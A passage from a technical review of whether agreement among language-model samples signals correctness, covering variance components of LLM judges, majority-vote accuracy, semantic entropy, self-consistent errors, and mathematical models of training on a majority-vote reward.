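The coefficient over samples is the correlation we would expect between two runs of the whole procedure with the same models and wordings. Among the four designs with 16 samples, the one with the highest coefficient follows the truth least closely, so repeatability is a poor basis for choosing between them.

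Even with unlimited models, wordings and samples, $V$ cannot fall below 0.10, and the correlation with truth cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.07/0.10}$, or 0.84. Of that 0.10, 0.03 is error common to all models. This error does not vary over any of the facets, so averaging over them cannot reduce it. A G study without trusted answers could not detect it either, because the study would give a single estimate of 0.10 for the question component and no way to tell how much of it followed the truth.

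Kishore deliberately added such an error to the simulated ratings by making all the models favour longer requests more than the human raters did. An average over three models and four wordings still had a generalizability coefficient of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with the human ratings. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with request length.

### Kane's sampling model

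In *A Sampling Model for Validity* (1982), the psychometrician Michael Kane used generalizability theory to define validity as well as reliability. He treated an attribute as an average over a broad universe of possible observations. Reliability is then how closely different estimates of that average agree, and validity is how accurate they are.

Testers often standardize conditions to make scores more consistent, for example by giving everyone the same task. Kane argues that this can increase reliability while lowering validity, because the error due to the standard condition is the same in every repetition and so cannot average out. Brennan describes a similar case, in which testers make all the tasks slight variations on one another. Students' results then agree better from task to task but represent a narrower range of skills.

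Standardizing the wording has this effect in the invented example. Suppose one model answers each question, and every sample uses a fresh wording. Two samples then share only the question and question-by-model components, so they correlate at 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. If every sample uses one standard wording, the correlation rises to 0.76. But a single sample correlates with the truth no better than before, and the correlation between an average of 16 samples and the truth falls from 0.65 with 16 wordings to 0.60 with the standard wording.

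A universe can also include different methods of measurement, such as written reports and direct observation. Brennan notes that this blurs the line between reliability and validity, much as Campbell and Fiske's continuum from similar to different methods does. For a maths problem, one could add a program that computes the answer. If the program did not make the mistakes common to language models, comparing its results with theirs could expose the error that remains after adding more models and wordings.

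### Variance components in real models

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated variance components from real model output. In one study, three models judged the safety of 141 replies, and Messing estimated what would make the average safety score vary if someone repeated the study. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8 percent of that variance, and their disagreements about particular replies for another 16.7 percent. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5 percent by itself, although its interaction with the judge added 12.4 percent.

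Random variation between repeated calls also contributed less than 0.5 percent of the variance, partly because the study averaged over so many calls. Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49 percent but require nine times as many calls. Using five wordings and repeating each call eight times would reduce it by only a further 5 percent and require 120 times as many calls as the design with one judge and one wording. The exact shares are uncertain because there were only three judges, but the judge-related components still accounted for at least 68 percent of the variance when any one judge was left out.

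Messing's second study is closer to a vote on maths problems, because it used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with an answer key. Differences between questions made up about 80 percent of the variance in average accuracy, the interaction of question and model 10.5 percent, and wording 2.7 percent. Differences between questions are error in an estimate of a model's average score, but in a vote they would count as signal, because the question is what is being measured. Using calls for three repetitions of every question made the error in estimated accuracy 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as when a D study guided the choice of questions and wordings.

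Models can differ even more when they judge a long text. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, gave seven models from different companies the same 1,946 transcripts of calls between company managers and financial analysts. The models scored each transcript on 13 measures, including sentiment and political risk, with identical prompts and a temperature of 0. On average, 34.4 percent of the variance came from differences between transcripts on which the models agreed, 33.4 percent from the models' general tendencies to score high or low, and 32.2 percent from the models' departures from those tendencies on particular transcripts.

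With those average shares, a single model has a generalizability coefficient of 34.4/(34.4 + 32.2), or 0.52. Averaging seven models raises it to 0.88, but the dependability coefficient reaches only 0.79 because the result still depends on how strict the chosen models are. Agreement varied greatly between measures. The transcripts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in sentiment, but only 4 percent on a task that told the models to count specific terms, such as names and dates, and divide by the length of the text. Evidently, the models did not all follow these clear rules in the same way. They also did not agree more when they reported high confidence.

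Differences between repeated samples sometimes account for much of the variance in scores. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that, for the originality of ideas, the choice of model accounted for 40.94 percent of the variance, the prompt for 36.43 percent, and repeated runs of the same model and prompt for 10.56 percent. For the number of ideas, the shares were 51.25, 4.22 and 33.70 percent. Taking more samples would therefore help much more with the number of ideas than with their originality, but the model was the largest source of variance in both.

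None of these components measures how much error the models share. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) looked for shared error by asking 16 models to rate the teaching in transcripts of primary school maths lessons, on seven aspects and with several kinds of prompt. They compared the ratings with an outside criterion, which was how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year after allowing for their earlier results and circumstances.

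The models' ratings agreed with one another more than with those of expert human raters, and often went in the opposite direction from the learning gains. Hardy and Kim decomposed the squared difference between ratings and gains. The choice of model accounted for about 7 percent of the variance in this error and the choice of prompt for about 2 percent, though the estimate for prompts was very uncertain. Interactions involving the particular lesson accounted for larger shares, such as 19 percent for the combination of model, aspect and lesson. When they tracked whether each rating was too high or too low, the combination of aspect and lesson accounted for much more of the variance. Different models often made errors in the same direction about the same aspect of the same lesson.

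Hardy and Kim also tried keeping only the ratings on which three models all agreed. These ratings often matched pupils' learning less well, which would be surprising if the models' errors were independent. They conclude that "consensus is not evidence of correctness with correlated errors".

Learning gains are a noisy criterion, and a transcript leaves out much of what happens in a classroom, so some of the gap may not come from the models. The effect may also be much larger or smaller for maths problems, which models see far more often in training than transcripts of real lessons. But maths problems have trusted answers, so researchers can check directly how often models are right when they agree.

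## Observational evidence: how well agreement predicts correctness

Researchers measure how well agreement predicts correctness by sampling many replies to a question, recording the share that give the majority answer, and checking that answer against the answer key. In models not trained on agreement, a larger share usually means the majority answer is more likely to be correct. The size of the difference depends on the task, and it can be very small on hard multiple-choice questions.

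### Why voting helps at all

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more accurate than the individual voters. Suppose voters choose between two options, each has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and their mistakes are independent. As *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) explains, the majority is then right more often than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows. If each of three voters is right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right 78 percent of the time. If each is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 35 percent of the time, and the majority of a very large group is almost always wrong.

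A maths problem has more than two possible answers, so it needs the plurality form of the theorem, which appears in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025). As the number of votes grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches 1 if the right answer is more probable than any other, 0 if some wrong answer is more probable, and $1/r$ if the right answer is one of $r$ answers tied for most probable. A model that is right only 20 percent of the time can therefore become almost perfectly accurate by voting, as long as each wrong answer comes up less than 20 percent of the time.

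Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.40, the right answer with probability 0.35, and another wrong answer with probability 0.25. One sample is right 35 percent of the time. A vote among 64 samples is right about 31 percent of the time, a vote among 300 about 16 percent, and a vote among 1,000 about 3 percent. If the right answer had probability 0.40 and the first wrong answer 0.35, the vote among 1,000 would be right about 97 percent of the time.

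Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-free steering*, give a formula for how quickly voting removes errors. Let $\Delta$ be the probability of the right answer minus that of its strongest rival. If $\Delta$ is positive, there are $K$ possible answers and the model draws $G$ independent samples, then

$$\Pr(\text{majority answer is wrong}) \le (K-1)\,e^{-G\Delta^2/2}$$

With three possible answers, a lead of 0.5 and 64 samples, the limit is below 0.1 percent. With a lead of 0.05, the limit is above 1 and so guarantees nothing. The formula does not apply when a wrong answer leads.

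Samples from one model with one prompt are independent draws, unlike the votes of people who talk to one another and read the same newspapers. But the samples all come from the same distribution, so a large vote finds whichever answer that distribution favours. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the agreement on wrong answers this shared distribution explains. They used some of a model's runs to estimate its preferences among the wrong answers to each question, simulated independent votes with those preferences, and compared the results with the agreement in a held-out run. For five open-weight models, the simulated votes agreed about as much as the real ones.

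For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the agreement on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and 59 to 78 percent on AIME problems. Many different people had collected the data using their own prompts, and the simulation accounted for the rest of the agreement once it let preferences vary from run to run. Evidently, samples with no link between them can agree on a wrong answer because the model is more likely to give that answer than other wrong ones.

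A larger winning margin can even mean that the majority is less likely to be right. For a choice between two options, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that the majority is right as $1/(1+(q/p)^d)$, where $p$ is each voter's chance of being right, $q = 1-p$, and $d$ is the margin in votes. If $p$ is 0.7, an 8–6 majority is right 84.5 percent of the time. If $p$ is 0.4, the same majority is right 31 percent of the time, and a 14–0 majority only 0.3 percent. Whether a unanimous vote is a sign of a correct answer therefore depends on how often the model faces questions where $p$ is above 0.5 and how often it faces questions where $p$ is below 0.5.

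### Accuracy by level of agreement

Agreement among samples predicts correctness well on many maths problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Vakada and colleagues found that a single sample from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 40.6 percent of the time, while the majority answer among 64 samples was right 79.7 percent. The majority answer was correct on 90.0 percent of problems with high agreement and 63.6 percent of those with low agreement.

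Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested a closely related model, Qwen2.5-7B, on GPQA Diamond, where the wrong options are meant to look plausible. Voting over 64 samples per question raised average accuracy only from 34.2 to 36.9 percent. It lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions, as the plurality theorem predicts when a wrong answer is the most common, but large gains on a few others outweighed these losses. When at least 75 percent of the samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5 percent of the time. For Llama-3-8B the figure was 28.6 percent, slightly worse than at lower levels of agreement, although this is based on only 35 questions and a model that was barely better than guessing.

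Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate course had drawn from three models in the GPT-4.1 family. The rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, was the most consistent on GPQA Diamond but no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. On 77 percent of the questions, at least 80 percent of its samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step reduced its error rate at that level of agreement from 39 to 28 percent. The exact model versions were not recorded in the original runs, but when Ding repeated the comparison using known model versions on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 was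 again more consistent and no more accurate.

More recent models make far fewer mistakes, but they still make many of them consistently. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They asked each question in several versions, for instance with the options reordered or the text paraphrased, and scored agreement across versions from 0 to 1. The score was at least 0.8 in 89.7 percent of cases. The answer was wrong in 5.8 percent of those cases, compared with 33.7 percent of the cases with lower scores.

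Low agreement was thus a strong warning sign. But 60 percent of errors were in answers with high agreement, because so many answers had high agreement. Discarding every answer with low agreement would have reduced the error rate only from 8.7 to 5.8 percent. In 78 percent of the errors with high agreement, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

| Task | Model | What counts as high agreement | Correct overall | Correct at high agreement | Source |
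|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH-500) | Qwen, 7B | Highest group | 79.7% | 90.0% | Vakada and colleagues |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | Qwen2.5-7B | At least 75% of samples | 36.9% | 52.5% | Bahuguna |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | Llama-3-8B | At least 75% of samples | 31.3% | 28.6% | Bahuguna |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | GPT-4.1 | At least 80% of samples | 48% | 52% | Ding |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | At least 80% of samples | 58% | 72% | Ding |
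| Finance | GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Score of at least 0.8 across versions | 91.3% | 94.2% | Zhang, Gondara and Novikova |

Results on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, are similar. According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 92 to 97 percent of the questions in one official test, and their few errors recurred in all five samples. On 1,037 other questions, voting corrected only 18 of GPT-5's answers. Small models gave the same answer every time on 35 to 45 percent of questions, and voting raised their accuracy by 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points.

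On short factual questions, agreement predicts correctness moderately well. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) asked several OpenAI models each question 100 times. Accuracy rose with the frequency of the most common answer, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal.

On a small set of 100 trivia questions, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared each answer from two models with three further samples. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for one model and 0.790 for the other, while the models' stated confidence had 0.956 and 0.937. The two models made only 17 errors between them, but in 6 of these all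 three further samples agreed with the wrong answer.

### Why wrong answers agree more on some tasks

The result of a vote depends on whether the wrong answers agree with each other, as well as on how many samples are right. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example with 12 wrong answers in a pool of stored replies. The expected accuracy of voting is 20.5 percent if all 12 are the same and 97.8 percent if they are all different.

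Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers coincide. If a question has $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ give the wrong answer $a$, the chance that two of them match is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For the wrong answers 40, 40 and 15 to the problem about Henry's ride, one of the three possible pairs matches, so $C$ is 1/3. Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with and without a long reasoning trace, keeping each model's parameters the same. With reasoning on, $C$ for the eight-billion-parameter model rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options on GPQA Diamond, $C$ would be 0.33.

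When a model is wrong, its samples are more likely to agree if it reasons. Reasoning increased $C$ in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five sets of questions. It also made the models more accurate, so the errors with and without reasoning came partly from different questions, which could have explained the increase. But $C$ still increased when only questions with at least two wrong samples in each mode were counted, in all nine comparisons that had enough of them.

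This did not make voting less useful overall, because the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right was 2.7 times smaller with reasoning on. Across the study's eight models, those with and without reasoning both gained about a quarter of the accuracy still available to them on MATH-500 when Althoubi took eight samples instead of one. None of seven ways of giving confident samples more weight reliably beat a plain vote on any combination of model and question set. One reason may be that samples in the minority can be just as confident. In a typical sample from Bahuguna's data that disagreed with the majority, the model still favoured its chosen option by odds of hundreds of millions to one when writing the answer.

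Multiple-choice questions also create agreement because a model may favour an option partly for its position in the list. According to Althoubi, majority accuracy in Ding's data fell from 50 to 29 percent when the options were shuffled. Free-form maths questions have no option positions to favour, and they have many more possible wrong answers.

### What semantic entropy misses

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group free-text replies by meaning, as the cluster reward does. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together because each implies the other. If $p_c$ is the share of probability in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

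$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Semantic entropy is 0 when all ten replies have the same meaning and 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings. For the question with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three answers. Semantic entropy would therefore flag this question as uncertain, whereas a majority-vote reward would usually favour the wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting mistakes across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignores meaning.

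Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, their term for errors that change with the random draw. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right form of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from its training data, such as common misconceptions. If a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the entropy is zero, the same as if it always named Canberra. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the answer was wrong in nearly half of the cases where every sample had the same meaning.

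In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors on trivia and school science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's greedy answer. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

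Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost from the definition, because self-consistent errors all have entropy near zero, while correct answers sometimes vary and so tend to look more uncertain. Detectors that do not use agreement also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on these errors, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent ones.

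Ambiguous questions cause a different problem. Someone who asks who won the World Cup in 2019 could mean women's football, men's cricket or men's rugby, which had different winners. If every sample names South Africa, the model is consistently taking the question to be about rugby, but the person may have meant another sport. If the samples name different countries, each may be right under some reading. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) still found that agreement predicted whether an answer was right much better than the model's own probabilities did. However, its main test accepted an answer that was correct under any reading, and scores were lower when the answer had to fit the intended one.

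### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

A model might learn to recognize a consistent error from its own internal state, even if agreement cannot reveal it. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy before answering. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic without a reasoning trace.

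This format let the researchers calculate two quantities exactly. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the correct option. Its output consistency was $1 - H/\ln M$, where $H$ is the entropy of its probabilities over the $M$ options, so 0 means an even spread and 1 means that one option has all the probability. If a model gives 97 percent to one of four options and 1 percent to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it is not.

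Yax and colleagues added a small set of trainable parameters to each model, along with a linear readout that turns its final internal activations into a confidence score. Training reduced the squared difference between that score and the original model's accuracy. The training and test questions covered different topics. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was only 0.04. After training, the readout's correlation with accuracy was 0.73, although some of the improvement may come from using a readout instead of asking the model to state a number.

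On academic and medical questions, this trained confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was often highly confident on questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25 percent, the level of random guessing, even though its true accuracy was close to zero on many questions.

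The result was the opposite for arithmetic, where the same model's correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. But the arithmetic test questions were very similar to the training questions. The test questions asked for products with a single-digit number, and the training questions included harder multiplication as well as sums and differences with single-digit numbers.

To find out whether similarity was responsible, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all the datasets. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic, but tracked consistency on academic and medical questions. The confidence of models trained on academic or medical questions tracked consistency on every dataset. Across 38,581 individual test questions, confidence was closer to accuracy when the question resembled the training questions, and moved towards consistency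 as the resemblance decreased.

Confidence also began to follow consistency early in training and began to follow accuracy only later. Confidence read from the middle of the network still followed consistency but mostly stopped following accuracy. The models were therefore not simply copying consistency from their final output probabilities.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one and have the same internal signal for both. On questions similar to those in training, it can learn from the labels which topics it gets wrong. On less similar questions, the best available guide to correctness is how strongly the model favours one answer, so an error it makes consistently "may not be detectable from the inside".

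Other evidence suggests that models' internal activations contain some trace of self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers on activations recorded after the models had answered. The classifiers detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.79, well above chance, even when the training questions came from a different dataset. However, both datasets consisted of factual questions, and the classifiers were still worse at detecting these errors than inconsistent ones. Adding activations from a second model improved detection, partly because different models often make different consistent errors.

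The models that Yax and colleagues trained were also fairly small, and a model that reasons at length might find mistakes it would miss when answering directly. But their results are a reason not to treat a model's confidence as an independent check on its agreement. On topics without trusted answers, even confidence trained to predict accuracy may mostly measure agreement.

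## Mathematical models of training on agreement

The evidence on how well agreement predicts correctness comes mostly from models that were not trained to agree with themselves. Rewarding agreement changes a model's answers, and researchers have derived equations that describe this change. In the simplest case, which treats one question in isolation, the model converges on the majority answer whether it is right or wrong. More elaborate mathematical models add a pressure that keeps other answers from disappearing, or let many questions share the same parameters.

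### One question in isolation

Reinforcement learning often maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. He and colleagues write this objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the new distribution over replies and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are, and it is zero when they match. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

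He and colleagues find the best $\pi$ with a general formula, but for a majority-vote reward it takes only calculus with one unknown. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference model gives the majority answer, and $q$ the probability that the new model gives it. The expected reward is $q$. The way to get from $p$ to $q$ with the smallest penalty is to scale up every reply that gives the majority answer by one factor and scale down every other reply by another. The objective is then

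$$q - \beta\left[q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

One fully optimized round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether that answer is right or wrong.

On the earlier question, a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.40, the right answer with probability 0.35 and another wrong answer with probability 0.25. If $\beta$ is 1 and the vote is large enough for the leading answer to win, one round of training multiplies the odds of that answer by $e$. The odds rise from 0.67 (0.40/0.60) to 1.81, which is a probability of 0.64. The other two answers share the remaining 0.36 in their old proportions, so the right answer drops to 0.21. The new model becomes the reference for the next round.

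| Rounds | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other wrong answer | Chance that two samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.87 |

After three rounds, pass@1 falls from 0.35 to 0.04, and the chance of at least one right answer in eight samples falls from 0.97 to 0.28. If the answer that started at 0.40 had been correct, pass@1 would have risen to 0.93, and the agreement column would have been the same.

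He and colleagues prove that the probability of the majority answer approaches 1 with further rounds. Each fully optimized round eventually multiplies the remaining gap by $e^{-1/\beta}$, or 0.37 when $\beta$ is 1. In the limit, the replies that give the majority answer keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model, so this process would not favour a sound reasoning trace over a lucky one. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had already stated that training on a majority-vote reward drives the most probable answer to probability 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

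This can still improve accuracy over a whole set of questions, because pass@1 would approach the starting model's majority accuracy. For the Qwen model that Vakada and colleagues tested on MATH-500, pass@1 would nearly double, though the model would settle on wrong answers to about a fifth of the problems. For the Qwen model that Bahuguna tested on GPQA Diamond, pass@1 would rise by less than three percentage points.

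### How far the theorem's assumptions hold

The theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote. That is a safe assumption when the vote includes very many samples, but with 64 samples on the example question, the right answer wins about 31 percent of the time. If it won the first vote and training fully optimized that round, its probability would jump from 0.35 to 0.59, and it would probably keep winning. Real updates are much smaller, so many votes affect the outcome before any answer is far enough ahead to keep winning reliably. Chance can still decide the outcome when the top two answers are close in probability, so the theorem is more accurate for questions where one answer is clearly the most likely.

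A second assumption is that each update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. This is doubtful near the end of training, when more and more groups are unanimous and contribute nothing to a GRPO update. The last few percent of convergence may therefore take longer than it would at the theorem's rate.

He et al. checked both assumptions by training a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15 percent at the first step to 98.5–99.8 percent at step 50. But growth was uneven. On the problem with the lowest initial share, the odds of the majority answer grew by about 14 percent per step up to step 10, 33 percent over the next ten steps, and 11 percent after that. The test also covered only four problems, and its votes of 1,024 samples were far larger than the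 groups of eight in the team's normal training.

The theorem's conclusion depends more on the penalty. The derivation penalizes drift from the model at the start of each round, so it never penalizes the total drift across rounds. But GRPO normally penalizes drift from a reference copy, and if that copy stays fixed at the starting model, the rounds do not compound. In the example, the second round then has the same optimum as the first, and the wrong majority answer stops at 0.64, with the right answer at 0.21.

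In practice, the usual penalty is too weak for this to help much. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) gives the coefficient in TTRL as 0.001. At that value, reaching the optimum once multiplies the majority answer's odds by $e^{1000}$, so its probability ends up at practically 1 even with a fixed reference. Keeping the wrong majority answer's probability below 0.90 in the example would require a $\beta$ of at least 0.38, almost 400 times as large. The comparison is rough because GRPO rescales the reward but not the penalty. Still, it is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that tuning the penalty changed when training went wrong but not whether it did.

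Even a strong penalty would only hold the model near its starting point, where the wrong answer already leads.

### How much exploration keeps other answers alive

Hwang and Hwang asked how strong exploration must be to prevent collapse. They define exploration as any term in the reward or training objective that keeps probability spread over many answers. They define collapse as the model settling on one answer to a question, even a right one, so collapse does not always reduce accuracy.

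Their main model has one question with $n$ possible answers. The reward for an answer is $p_i$, the chance that another sample gives the same one, which is close to the cluster reward described earlier. Exploration pulls every answer towards the uniform probability $1/n$ with strength $c$. A model turns a number called a logit into the probability of each answer, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Training changes the logit $z_i$ at the rate

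$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\Big(p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\Big) + c\Big(\frac{1}{n} - p_i\Big)$$

The sum is the chance that two samples agree. The first term raises answer probabilities that are above that chance and lowers the rest. The second term raises probabilities below $1/n$ and lowers those above it.

Suppose one answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally. Setting the rate to zero and simplifying shows that reward and exploration balance when

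$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

This expression equals $1/n$ when the leader is level with the others. It peaks at $n/(4(n-1))$ when the leader has half the probability, and falls to zero as the leader takes everything. Those first two values separate three regimes. With ten possible answers they are 0.10 and about 0.28:

| Strength of exploration | What training settles on |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | One dominant answer |
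| From 0.10 to 0.28 | Either a dominant answer or an even spread, depending on the start |
| Above 0.28 | An even spread over all ten answers |

In the middle regime, exploration works best early. If the leading answer starts with a probability of 0.20 and the other nine are equally likely, an exploration strength of 0.18 is enough to stop it from taking over. Once the leading answer reaches a probability of 0.50, the strength must exceed 0.28.

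The three-answer example has boundaries at strengths of 0.33 and 0.375. At a strength of 0.2, training raises the probability of the wrong majority answer from 0.40 to 0.84 and leaves the other two at 0.08 each. Eight samples would still include the right answer at least once about half the time, but it is no longer more likely than the other wrong answer. At a strength above 0.375, all three answers would end at one third.

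For the majority-vote reward, Hwang and Hwang have exact calculations for the case of one leading answer and equal rivals, but no general proof. With ten answers and groups of 16, the boundaries are 0.36 and 0.77, compared with estimates of 0.09 and 0.24 for the agreement reward at the same group size. A setting that works for one reward may therefore be far too weak for the other.

A bonus for rare answers counts as exploration here. Raising the sampling temperature does not, because it changes how quickly one answer takes over, but not whether it does. Near the end of training, a typical group of eight that still disagrees has seven samples with the leading answer and one with another. The seven each get a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. If the bonus is minus the logarithm of an answer's share of the group, the rare answer gets a bonus of $\ln 8$, or 2.08, and the common one gets $\ln(8/7)$,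 or 0.13. The difference is 1.95, so the bonus outweighs the reward when its coefficient is above 1/1.95, or 0.51.

That holds if the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The standard deviation in this group is only 0.33, so the division triples the gap between the rewards. A bonus added after the division needs a coefficient of about 1.55 to reverse the dominance of one answer, or 1.38 to prevent it when the model starts with varied answers.

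### Why exploration does not promote a right minority answer

Exploration of this kind, however strong, cannot move an answer ahead of one that starts out more probable. This holds if the reward and the exploration term treat all answers alike, so that swapping the labels on two answers would only swap what happens to them. Two answers with equal probability would then change at the same rate and stay equal, and the equations imply that they were also equal at every earlier time. In a smooth process, the right answer's probability would have to equal a wrong one's before overtaking it, so the right answer could not have started behind.

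Hwang and Hwang prove this for the expected update on a single question. The proof covers the pull towards uniform probabilities, the entropy bonus and the bonus for rare answers, with or without GRPO's division. In real training, chance and parameters shared with other questions can still change the order. Deliberately promoting a correct minority answer requires something that treats answers differently, such as a verifier that can reject a consistent mistake.

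They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 steps on 128 MATH-500 problems, with eight samples per vote. They used the answer key to choose the problems so that the starting model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as settled if at least 95 percent of the samples gave the same answer, and left out of the count any problem where one answer already had at least 90 percent at the start.

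In six runs with the majority-vote reward alone, 66 to 79 percent of the problems had settled by the end. Adding a rare-answer bonus with coefficient 0.6 before the division reduced that to at most 2 percent, while adding the same bonus after the division left 62 to 77 percent settled. Tests with other coefficients put the threshold between 0.45 and 0.6 for a bonus added before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 for one added after, which fits the predictions of 0.51 and 1.38.

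Pass@32 was 0.710 with the bonus and 0.561 without it, so the bonus kept right answers available on many more problems. Pass@1 rose only from 0.354 before training to 0.365 with the bonus, but it rose to 0.481 with the majority-vote reward alone. The 0.481 is close to what the sharpening theorem implies, since the majority answer before training was right on half of these problems.

Having more correct answers among the samples helps only if a selector can identify them. Hwang and Hwang used a separate model, trained to score the steps of a solution, to choose among 32 samples. Its choices were correct 56.9 percent of the time after training with the bonus, 52.6 percent after training without it, and 60.3 percent for the untrained model, so with this selector both kinds of training made the result worse. The study used one small model and deliberately difficult problems, and did not compare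 the bonus with other remedies. Its evidence for the thresholds is stronger than its evidence on how exploration affects accuracy in general.

### Many questions that share parameters

The models so far treat each question separately and predict that accuracy will end near the starting model's majority accuracy, but in some training runs it ends much lower. In one experiment, He and colleagues collected a single set of votes on 1,024 questions and used it for 1,024 updates. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, as the theorem predicts, but accuracy on three separate maths contests fell to zero. Another test by Hwang and Hwang suggests a possible cause. A model answered 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter each, and training led it to give mostly the same letter across all of them.

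In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding explains such failures by the fact that all questions share the network's parameters. The simplest version has $N$ questions, each with two possible answers, plus and minus. The logit of question $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that question alone and $v$ is common to all of them. A positive logit means that the model prefers plus. In a language model, the shared part $v$ could be a preference for a certain format, for short answers or for a particular number, and $\lambda$ is how strongly it affects each question.

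If three samples vote and $p$ is the probability of plus, the average push that training gives to a question's logit is

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

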